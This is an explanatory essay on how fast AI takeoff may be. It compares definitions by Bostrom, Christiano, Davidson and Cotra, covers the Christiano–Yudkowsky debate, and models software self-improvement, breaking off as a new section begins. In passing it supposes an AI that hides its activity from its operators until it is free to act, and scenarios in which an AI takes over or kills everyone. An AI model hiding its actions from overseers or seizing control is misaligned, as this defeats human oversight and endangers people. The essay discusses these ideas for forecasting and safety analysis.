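# Slow and fast AI takeoff: how much of the economy early AGI reaches, and who controls it

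## What AI takeoff is and how its speed is defined

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. Much of the disagreement about it concerns the world just before the strongest AI arrives. People who expect a slow takeoff think weaker AI will have transformed the economy by then, whereas those who expect a fast one think the decisive progress will happen inside a few laboratories while most firms and households carry on roughly as before.

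The word "slow" misleads newcomers, because a slow takeoff can still be fast. In the usual version, the world economy doubles in about four years, which has not happened in living memory. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, dislikes the vocabulary for this reason, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

Discussions of takeoff often refer to two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Authors define AGI in different ways. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, set a lower bar in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, requiring only that systems can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level.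 In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) complains that people often water the term down, and suspects that those who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately use a weak definition. The definition affects estimates of takeoff speed, because a forecaster with a low bar for AGI starts measuring takeoff earlier and so gets a longer takeoff from the same events.

### Doubling times

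Several arguments about takeoff rely on world output, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Davidson, in the report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts it at about $100 trillion, roughly half of which pays for human labour.

Economists usually give growth as a percentage per year, but writers on takeoff prefer doubling times. If output doubles in T years at a steady annual growth rate g, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

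| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% (roughly today's rate) |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Because growth compounds, the difference is larger than it looks from the percentages. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 19% a year would become more than fifty times larger in that time.

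### Where the idea came from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at the start of a 2013 report, Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but he gave no timescale. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the speed in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself far past everything around it "on a timescale of weeks or hours" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). Hanson replied with the example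 of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and then lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so no small group would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He still expected rapid growth, and Yudkowsky described Hanson's extrapolation from earlier growth spurts as an economy that doubles every month.

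The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to takeoff speed and gave time ranges for "slow", "moderate" and "fast" takeoffs. In February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a blog post, "Takeoff speeds", that shifted attention from what happens after AGI to what happens before it and proposed a test based on world output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over from Hanson as the main advocate of the gradualist view, and adds that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

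### Four definitions

Bostrom's definition is the simplest. Start the clock when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stop it when a machine is radically superintelligent. The takeoff is fast if that took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between the ranges. Nobody seems to mind.)

Behind the ranges stands a small model, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

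rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of it. Suppose that after the crossover, effort equals c × I, where I is the system's intelligence and c is a constant, and that recalcitrance stays at a constant R. Then dI/dt = (c/R) × I, so intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 × R/c units of time. The feedback alone doesn't determine the speed, because a doubling could take decades or hours depending on R/c. Bostrom argued that effort would rise and recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

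The guide's author was unconvinced, and gave an example to show how far an ordinary project is from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as quickly. A project has to supply a very large share of its own inputs before this feedback loop has much effect.

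A more basic problem with Bostrom's measure is that its start and end points are both hard to identify. Cotra calls the two terms "very slippery", and it is difficult to say how "super" an intelligence has to be without naming something it should be able to do. Bostrom himself describes several possible end points. One is an AI as capable as the whole of human civilisation, and another is "strong superintelligence", which is more capable still.

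Christiano's test avoids the problem by measuring world output instead of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if there is a "complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. In a slow takeoff, then, the economy grows by an average of about 19% a year for four years before it grows by 100% in a single year. If growth goes from roughly today's 3% to 100% without such a period in between, takeoff is fast. The test concerns only the order of these doublings, so a slow takeoff could begin next year or in 2150.

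This definition can also be applied to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searches estimates of world output back to prehistory for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many, and finds two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without having doubled before in as little as 24,000 years, though the records that far back are thin. All growth since then has been slow by this definition, including the Industrial Revolution. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual, but not the first if those estimates are reliable.

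Yudkowsky has objected that the test does not describe what he believes. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he accepted that output would not double over four years before it doubled in one, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. But he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. Read strictly, Christiano's test cannot classify this scenario, because nobody is left to produce the output. People on both sides still call it "fast", which seems right because weaker AI had no large effect beforehand.

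Davidson measures the run-up to AGI directly, by the share of cognitive work AI could take over. His takeoff is the number of years between AI that "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, where each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. The phrase needs unpacking:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that a human brain does. A plumber's job contains some, such as making sense of what the pipes look like.
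- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the engineering and reorganisation needed to use the AI, and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. They need not actually do so.
- "Automate" asks for more than "perform". There must be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone now doing the task.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% would be too low, because one isolated success such as automated driving might reach it. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the world. Twenty percent corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to labour. Davidson also acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses, since the share of tasks AI could do is hard to observe and the total keeps changing as new tasks are created.

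The period Bostrom measures begins about where Davidson's ends. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks people disagree more about how quickly AI will go from sub-human but hugely important to human-level. His model's median for that period is about three years, and he guesses that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than one year.

Cotra's definition, from February 2026, is the newest of the four. It measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. The unit is one year of progress at the average pace at which scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improved processes over the past twenty years, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Takeoff speed is the number of these units each subsequent calendar year would contain if AI became able to do all the intellectual work of those scientists and engineers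 in 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses similar terms, with decades of scientific and technological progress compressed into years or months.

Cotra sketches how the familiar camps would answer. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a loop of software improvement that yields vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, but afterwards inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but software alone cannot sustain the loop. Machines must also take over the physical work behind AI, such as making chips and building chip factories. That takes longer, and its effects on the physical world begin to show before AI can do all of science. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of the automation of science.

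Cotra's essay describes a third position, that there will be no takeoff at all. She suspects that most people who are unworried about catastrophic risk from AI hold it. They may well expect something they would call AGI soon, but they think that automating scientific research would only make it go modestly faster, or keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. In their view, AGI would be the next innovation that sustains 2% growth in the richest economies for a while longer, or perhaps adds half a percentage point, which would shorten the doubling time from about 35 years to 28. By Christiano's test this is neither a slow nor a fast takeoff, since the economy never doubles in four years or in one. Debates that consider only slow and fast takeoff leave these people out, and Cotra argues that their disagreement with everyone else now explains much of the dispute over how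 dangerous AI is. For instance, whether a six-month lead in AI would let one country impose its will on the rest depends heavily on whether six months is equivalent to a few years of weapons development or several centuries.

### Arrival date, smoothness and diffusion

Takeoff speed is separate from the date at which AGI arrives, though the two get mixed up. Someone can expect AGI in two years followed by decades of gradual change, or AGI in 2080 followed by superintelligence a week later. Cotra thinks the first combination has become common. By Cotra's account, people ten years ago argued about whether AGI might be as near as twenty years away, and now even many people who doubt the dangers expect it within ten years.

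Still, in Davidson's framework, evidence that AGI is near is also some evidence for a fast takeoff. If AGI turns out to be easy to build, the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is probably small. Developers will also reach the one-fifth level while their largest training runs use only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, so they can close much of the gap by buying or diverting more chips.

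A takeoff can be smooth, meaning free of jumps, and still be fast, as when a quantity doubles every week. People often blur this distinction by using "gradual" to mean both slow and smooth. Smooth progress in a technology also doesn't guarantee smooth effects. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, and there were earlier experimental systems too, but none of these produced much net power. Likewise, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Christiano's side replies that engineers trying to make AI useful will probably make its usefulness rise steadily. Someone could dispute this claim about how capability turns into impact and still fully agree that capability itself will grow smoothly.

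Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use by firms, governments and households. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, which changes little because design is no longer what delays vaccines. Surveys of AI researchers give a rough sense of how far apart they place capability and use. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. Both dates may be outdated by now, but the 69-year gap between them matters more here. Some of that gap must come from the wording of the questions, since rephrasing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

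### One history under four definitions

The same events can count as a slow takeoff under one definition and a fast takeoff under another. Suppose that in January 2030 AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. Firms adopt it eagerly, growth rises, and world output doubles between the start of 2034 and the end of 2037. In March 2038 a laboratory completes the first AGI, with enough chips to run it everywhere. The system overhauls its own software and becomes a superintelligence nine days later. But people or machines still have to build and test whatever it designs. Over the following twelve months, physical technology advances as far as it would have in fifteen years at the old pace, and in 2039 world output doubles within a single year for the first time.

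| Definition | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Nine days from AGI to superintelligence | Fast |
| Christiano | Output doubled over four years before it doubled in one | Slow |
| Davidson | Eight years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Slow, against a median of about three |
| Cotra | Fifteen years of physical progress in one calendar year | Far short of the fast view's centuries |

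In this world, a newspaper reader would be right to call the mid-2030s the largest boom in history, and an engineer in the laboratory would also be right to say they had never seen anything like those nine days.

Suppose instead that regulators and cautious managers keep AI out of most workplaces until the end of 2038, so that output keeps growing at 3% a year and then doubles in 2039. The same AI systems still arrive on the same dates. Bostrom's measure still gives nine days and Davidson's eight years, because neither depends on whether anyone uses the technology, but the takeoff is now fast by Christiano's test.

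## The argument that weaker AI will transform the economy first

Christiano's test only sorts takeoffs into slow and fast. His 2018 essay also argued that a slow one is more likely, and the argument is short enough to set out in four lines:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would raise economic growth and military power by almost as much.
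3. People invest heavily in whatever is useful and design AI to be useful, so its usefulness will rise steadily.
4. Therefore AGI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, and he and Christiano argued about it on and off until November. The 2018 essay had anticipated some of Yudkowsky's objections, so some of Christiano's replies come from it and others from the exchange.

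### A larger effect, sooner

According to the essay, slower takeoff means faster progress, in the sense that AI transforms the economy sooner if the arrival date of superintelligence is held fixed. Suppose that date is 2040. In a fast takeoff, economic growth stays near 3% a year until almost 2040, then jumps to something like 3,000%. In a slow takeoff, growth has to pass through 30% on the way up, so AI has already transformed the economy by, say, 2037.

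Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed. The two sides disagree partly about how hard intelligence is to build, and that date depends on the answer. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too. On a single graph of both forecasts, he said, the slow line would start to rise shortly before the fast line peaked, and would peak after it. Counting from the present, then, AI transforms the world later in the slow forecast.

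Both comparisons are legitimate. Christiano's is more useful for predicting what the world will look like when superintelligence is close, and Yudkowsky's for estimating how long people have to prepare.

### From similar technology to similar effects

Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse AI will come first, but thought this proved very little. In hindsight, people can always find a precursor, such as the not-quite-critical nuclear pile or the Wright brothers' prototypes. The premise would also be true whether the worse system came five years earlier or five days earlier, and only the longer gap would give an economy time to change.

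He objected much more strongly to the next step, which inferred similar effects from similar technology. A precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact. He knew of no forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and drew a tenth of its transactions. A small technical difference can also push a system over a threshold set by its environment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave, whereas one that could hide everything would be free to act.

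Christiano replied that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology a precursor would contain. If one AI can improve itself into a superintelligence within a day, then some years earlier another AI could have done it within a month, and would have become superintelligent first. He applied the same reasoning to war: a country that could buy total dominance with AI could have bought a large military advantage earlier, for less money. Yudkowsky thought this took the hardest part for granted. In his scenario, the winning AI has drastically improved itself and invented molecular manufacturing, and the model from six months earlier did not get 95% of the way there.

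Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which technologies to compare AI with. Christiano's list included cars, trains, rockets, solar panels, semiconductors and genome sequencing, all of which started out poor and improved with investment. The Wright Flyer also needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered much, by which time aviation had become an industry. He accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. By his estimate, a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made nuclear weapons a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an absurd one. Yudkowsky answered that someone can always find a graph that makes an event look like business as usual.

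### Useful systems that nobody may use

Yudkowsky's other reason for doubting that weaker AI would have large effects is regulation. He said that people who wanted to double output could already open their borders and build houses, but the law forbids this and will forbid AI to build houses too. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, since few of them are about language. A car that drives itself perfectly in 99% of situations is "economically almost worthless" in existing cities, though someone could design a new city around it if new cities were allowed. In his view, the modern economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy.

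Christiano thought Yudkowsky was wrong to focus on housing and healthcare, which everyone agrees are slow to change. He expected explosive growth to begin in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, power lines and, above all, computing hardware, and thought it improbable that every jurisdiction in the world would refuse to build these things. Cotra, who joined the conversation, added that much of this work, such as chip design and logistics, happens out of public view, where regulators intervene less.

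Yudkowsky conceded that if making computer chips accounted for 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, that would start to look like part of the explosion he expected. But this would add only 7.5% to world output, far short of a slow takeoff. For the chip sector to double world output while everything else stood still, it would have to grow about 41-fold, multiplying by about 2.5 each year for four years. A slow takeoff therefore requires either a computing boom that extreme or AI that raises output in many ordinary businesses, including some that regulators watch closely.

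### Whether anyone can get far ahead

The premise about investment is meant to rule out the sudden arrival of an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that if someone could raise enough money to train such an AI, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of enormous profits. Many people look for large profits where they are available, so no one finds a huge improvement that everyone else has missed.

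Steady improvement in this sense leads to a slow takeoff only if it is slow enough. Christiano pictured total output as the sum of what people produce and what AI produces, with the AI part growing faster. He guessed that AI's impact would take about a year to double around the point where the two parts are equal. If people produce a constant 100 units a year and AI's contribution starts at 1 and doubles annually, total output runs 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164, 228. This is a slow takeoff, because output more than doubles over the last four years and never grows by more than 39% in a single year. If AI's contribution instead grows twentyfold each year, total output runs 101, 120, 500, which is a fast takeoff, although the curve is just as smooth. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point about Everest, where each spot on the face is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away,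 but you still wouldn't want to ski down it.

Yudkowsky thinks the investor argument describes a world in which everyone already knows the route to AGI. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets", meaning things that people could find out but mostly haven't. Christiano's view rules out a secret that would let one group spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million. Yet important inventions often come from the edge of a busy field. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with the world's spending on vehicles. Christiano agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from the crowded, well-funded part of the field.

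Christiano and Yudkowsky tested this disagreement on two cases. The first was AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat one of the best human Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky treated it as a break in the trend. Christiano calculated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and that the strongest of AlphaGo's successors stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years' progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he still put DeepMind about ten years ahead of schedule, double his first guess. He attributed the jump to the field's neglect. A single programmer could hold the record in Go, so a large laboratory could leap ahead just by entering the field, but nobody could do that in a field where trillions of dollars had already been invested.

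Then in November 2021 a system called EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, roughly two hours of play. Yudkowsky suggested that this result, if true, "straight-up" falsified Christiano's view, because DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. The real gap was much smaller. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated that the best comparable version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames as EfficientZero, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of roughly fourfold and twofold. DeepMind also had similar results, which it published almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point, partly blaming his haste, and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress for software.

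One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a crucial part of AI might depend on an undiscovered algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly as problems get larger, so that a single discovery could make typical problems a hundred times quicker to solve. Christiano knew of no such discovery that had had a significant economic effect, but said that even one example would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

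### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument against him came from biology. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, with brains about a third the size of ours, but they have no science and very little technology. If natural selection had consistently favoured technological ability, the comparison would suggest that tripling a brain and adjusting it slightly can turn an animal with almost no power over the world into one that dominates it. The "slightly worse AI" might then resemble a chimpanzee, and AI might be no use to anyone until shortly before AGI.

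His answer was that natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and that technological ability came as a side effect. A process that changes one trait gradually can change others abruptly. AI developers aim directly for economic usefulness, which evolution never selected for in chimpanzees, so an AI at a chimpanzee's level would be very different from a chimpanzee. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2018.

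*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's answer. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to build culture, meaning the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and add to it. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will keep working on whatever makes AI more capable. The essay questions whether developers will pursue every simple, powerful change. A commenter on the essay thought this missed the point, because Christiano's answer depends on what developers are aiming at and doesn't require them to be good at it. On the commenter's view, developers as blind as evolution would still produce a gradual takeoff if they judged each system by its usefulness.

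Yudkowsky accepted that different aims should change the curve somewhat, but said Christiano had not shown that they would change it in the way that suited his argument. He argued that chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because they lack general intelligence, and that no amount of selection for narrow skills would have fixed that. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, but after what must have been a fairly small number of genetic changes, they could handle chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that, whatever evolution was selecting for, there are designs for minds in which a small modification produces a huge range of abilities, and that an AI developer might come across one too.

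Christiano guessed that the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes mostly from having more neurons, since brains had already been growing quickly among primates and birds. Yudkowsky pointed out that elephant brains are three or four times heavier than ours, so if size were the main factor, elephants should have become intelligent more easily than we did, and large dinosaurs long before that. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer connections between neurons, and that intelligence may not have been very useful to dinosaurs. When she pressed him on whether this showed a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky said his model didn't strictly require one. He expected that their common ancestor already had about 95% of whatever set our lineage apart from the dinosaurs. That considerably weakens the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for a last-minute breakthrough.

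He also used the biology to argue that AGI research might attract little money until shortly before the end, because its early versions would make mediocre robots. For most of history, an investor in fast runners would have backed cheetahs, because human intelligence made nobody faster than a cheetah until very late, when there were enough clever people with enough accumulated knowledge to build vehicles. Christiano replied that the analogy omits what he cares about most, which is that half-developed AI can help engineers design robots, chips and further AI, whereas half-developed human intelligence didn't help natural selection breed better cheetahs. Christiano expected AI to be enormously valuable for this work years before it could do everything.

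A later essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, draws a similar contrast between human evolution and AI development. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesised sudden leap in AI capabilities.) Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, so our ancestors gained a great deal once they could pass knowledge on. Developers also train each new AI model from scratch. Reusing the work that went into earlier models would help, but far less than culture helped our ancestors, because each leading model uses many times more computation than its predecessor. If the multiple is ten, all the earlier models together used about one ninth as much computation as the newest one (a tenth plus a hundredth plus a thousandth, and so on).

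The chimpanzee comparison shows that minds can cross a threshold beyond which small improvements in design have enormous consequences. It is a poor guide to whether AI will be economically useless just below that threshold, because chimpanzees, unlike AI systems, were not developed to do paid work.

### Self-improvement and the chain reaction

Christiano's essay applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, arguing that a system that is mediocre at it will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky thought this got the mathematics of feedback wrong. He returned to the example of the nuclear pile, where a reaction can die away in one pile and grow rapidly in another that is only slightly better. The outcome depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If that average is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about a twenty-thousandth of its starting level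 after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

Christiano accepted that feedback from AI improving itself could become explosive, but he expected mediocre self-improving AI to come first, working alongside human researchers and speeding up progress noticeably. He imagined AI capability doubling about once a year, mainly through human effort. AI would become the main source of progress once its own efforts could improve it about as quickly, and the next doublings might take six months, then three. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. According to Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how long the first AI able to improve itself to superintelligence unaided would take to do so. Yudkowsky expects it to need little time. Christiano expects it to need so long that no one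 would bother, and expects the time required to fall gradually after that, perhaps halving each year.

Christiano's sequence of six months, three months, one and a half months, and so on without end adds up to twelve months. So even on his account, the last stretch could be over within a year of AI taking the lead in its own development. Whether weaker AI transforms the economy first then depends largely on how long the stage before that lasts and how strong the feedback from automated AI research is.

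### How often has progress jumped?

Christiano originally chose a ratio of four years to one because he believed it would break every plausible historical precedent. The two prehistoric exceptions that AI Impacts found in 2020 count against that belief, but they rest on rough estimates of world output. The researchers took these estimates from a Wikipedia table based mostly on data that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998.

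Nobody measured output in 10,000 BC, so the early figures are essentially population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. The older exception, the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, also relies on extrapolation. Output had grown by about $0.6 billion over the preceding 15,000 years. At that rate, the $1.8 billion of growth needed for a doubling would have taken 45,000 years, well over the 24,000 that would have made the later doubling unexceptional. A third candidate, the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, did not qualify. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within an earlier window ending in 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 was recovery, because output had shrunk between 1100 and 1300.

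Christiano acknowledged that he had been wrong about precedent, though he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look less sharp. He described a fast takeoff as something like the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He kept his estimate of about 30% for fast takeoff by his own test, with 10% to 20% on the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines. That seems reasonable, because two rough cases from prehistory are enough to show that growth can accelerate this sharply, but the shift to farming happened over thousands of years.

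The organisation has also searched the history of individual technologies for sudden jumps above trend, in measures such as steamship size and bridge length, and found ten relatively clear ones. The jump in bridge length followed a new theory of bridge design, the kind of single powerful insight that Christiano doubts AI will depend on. These cases are evidence against the idea that technology always improves smoothly, but much weaker evidence about whether its economic effects could arrive all at once, because a record-breaking bridge is a far smaller change than a doubling of world output.

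### What language models have shown since 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a decisive bet, but they said what they expected from Codex, OpenAI's newly released programming model. Christiano predicted a series of "crappy coding assistants", each slightly less crappy than the last, that would speed up programming considerably well before anything drastic happened. He suggested that Codex's annual revenue might quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

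Events favor Christiano's description, because it ruled out more possible outcomes. Coding assistants went from suggesting the next few lines to completing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, with many imperfect but useful versions in between. But his numbers were far too low. Five doublings from $10 million come to $320 million, and coding tools now earn billions. AI did become more useful in stages, but much faster than Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, expected, and fast enough progress through those stages leads to a fast takeoff.

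The premise about investment has also held up well. In 2021 Christiano estimated that language modelling was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely for the descendants of those models, and the systems closest to AGI are also the ones that companies are selling. A strange prototype from a neglected area of research could still overtake them, as Yudkowsky said it might, but it would be competing with a far larger and better-funded field than the one he was describing.

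The whole argument now rests on the remaining claim, that slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. World output is still growing nowhere near 19% a year. Some people conclude that takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun, since none of the doublings has happened. Others say it clearly has, because existing models do things that most people once assumed would require AGI, and already make programmers and mathematicians more productive. The question is hard to settle partly because the models' abilities are so uneven. "Slightly worse" suggested a system a little below human level at everything, but today's models are far better than most people at some tasks and unreliable at others. A firm that needs the whole job done may get little from a system that can do most of it, as with the car that copes with 99% of situations.

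The timing of AGI matters too, because the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. If the one-year doubling began in January 2031, world output would need to grow by an average of 19% a year from January 2027. The sooner AGI comes, the harder it is for weaker AI to transform the economy first, however useful that AI may be. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger made a related argument, which Yudkowsky endorsed. A four-year doubling requires that weaker AI capable of transforming the economy be possible, that it not lead to superintelligence within those four years, that developers choose to build it, that businesses put it to many different uses and that regulators let them. If each of these five conditions had an 80% probability and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about one in three. But the prospect of enormous profits makes developers,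 businesses and governments all more willing, so the conditions are connected and the true chance should be higher.

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, a sign that would come earlier than a full doubling. Yudkowsky doubted it, but said that if AI caused this growth, rather than a rebound from something like a pandemic, he would accept it as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

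## The argument that automated AI research will outrun the economy

Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, over years in which it would also transform factories and offices. People who expect a fast takeoff point out that AI research depends little on either. A laboratory that already has its chips can improve its software without finding new customers or waiting for new buildings.

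### The loop inside a laboratory

An AI system's software is everything apart from the chips, including the training method, the training data and the code that lets the model use tools. Suppose a laboratory's AI can do all the work of the people who improve this software. The laboratory runs as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies look for ways to get the same results with less computing power. When they find one, the laboratory can switch to the better software almost at once. The same chips then run more copies, or cleverer ones, and this larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner. Better chips would help too, but they usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

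Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether such a loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is what they mean by a software intelligence explosion. The condition is demanding. Nearly every technology feeds back on itself to some extent, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour or in computing power from outside the loop. (That paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is stricter than most people's usage.)

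The automated workforce could be enormous from the first day. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many automated researchers OpenAI could run. Its chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day, and a model uses about half a million tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models. A company that used all this capacity for research would have none left for its customers, but even a tenth of the low estimate of 2 million would be 200,000 researchers. Eth and Davidson therefore expect progress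 to become much faster soon after full automation, whether or not it keeps accelerating.

### A simple model

Whether it goes on accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better software gives the laboratory more researchers, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of the software, measured by how much research a given chip can do, and let R be all the software research done so far. With suitable units, a simple model says that

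A = R^r

where r is the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

To double A, the laboratory has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But with a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory's monthly research is proportional to A, so it does twice as much per month as during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

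At r = 1 the two effects cancel out and the doublings come at a steady pace. Below 1 they slow down, and above 1 they speed up. If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to the model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1.00 | 40 months | No limit |
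| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months | 37 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 14 months |

With r = 1.2, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.2 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 37 months. Taken literally, the model implies that A becomes infinite at that point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. A fixed set of chips can do only so much computation, however good the software. Progress could also stall well before that limit, perhaps because neural networks can't be improved further or because training data runs out. So r has to fall below 1 eventually. The model is still informative if that happens late, because ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

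### Estimating r from history

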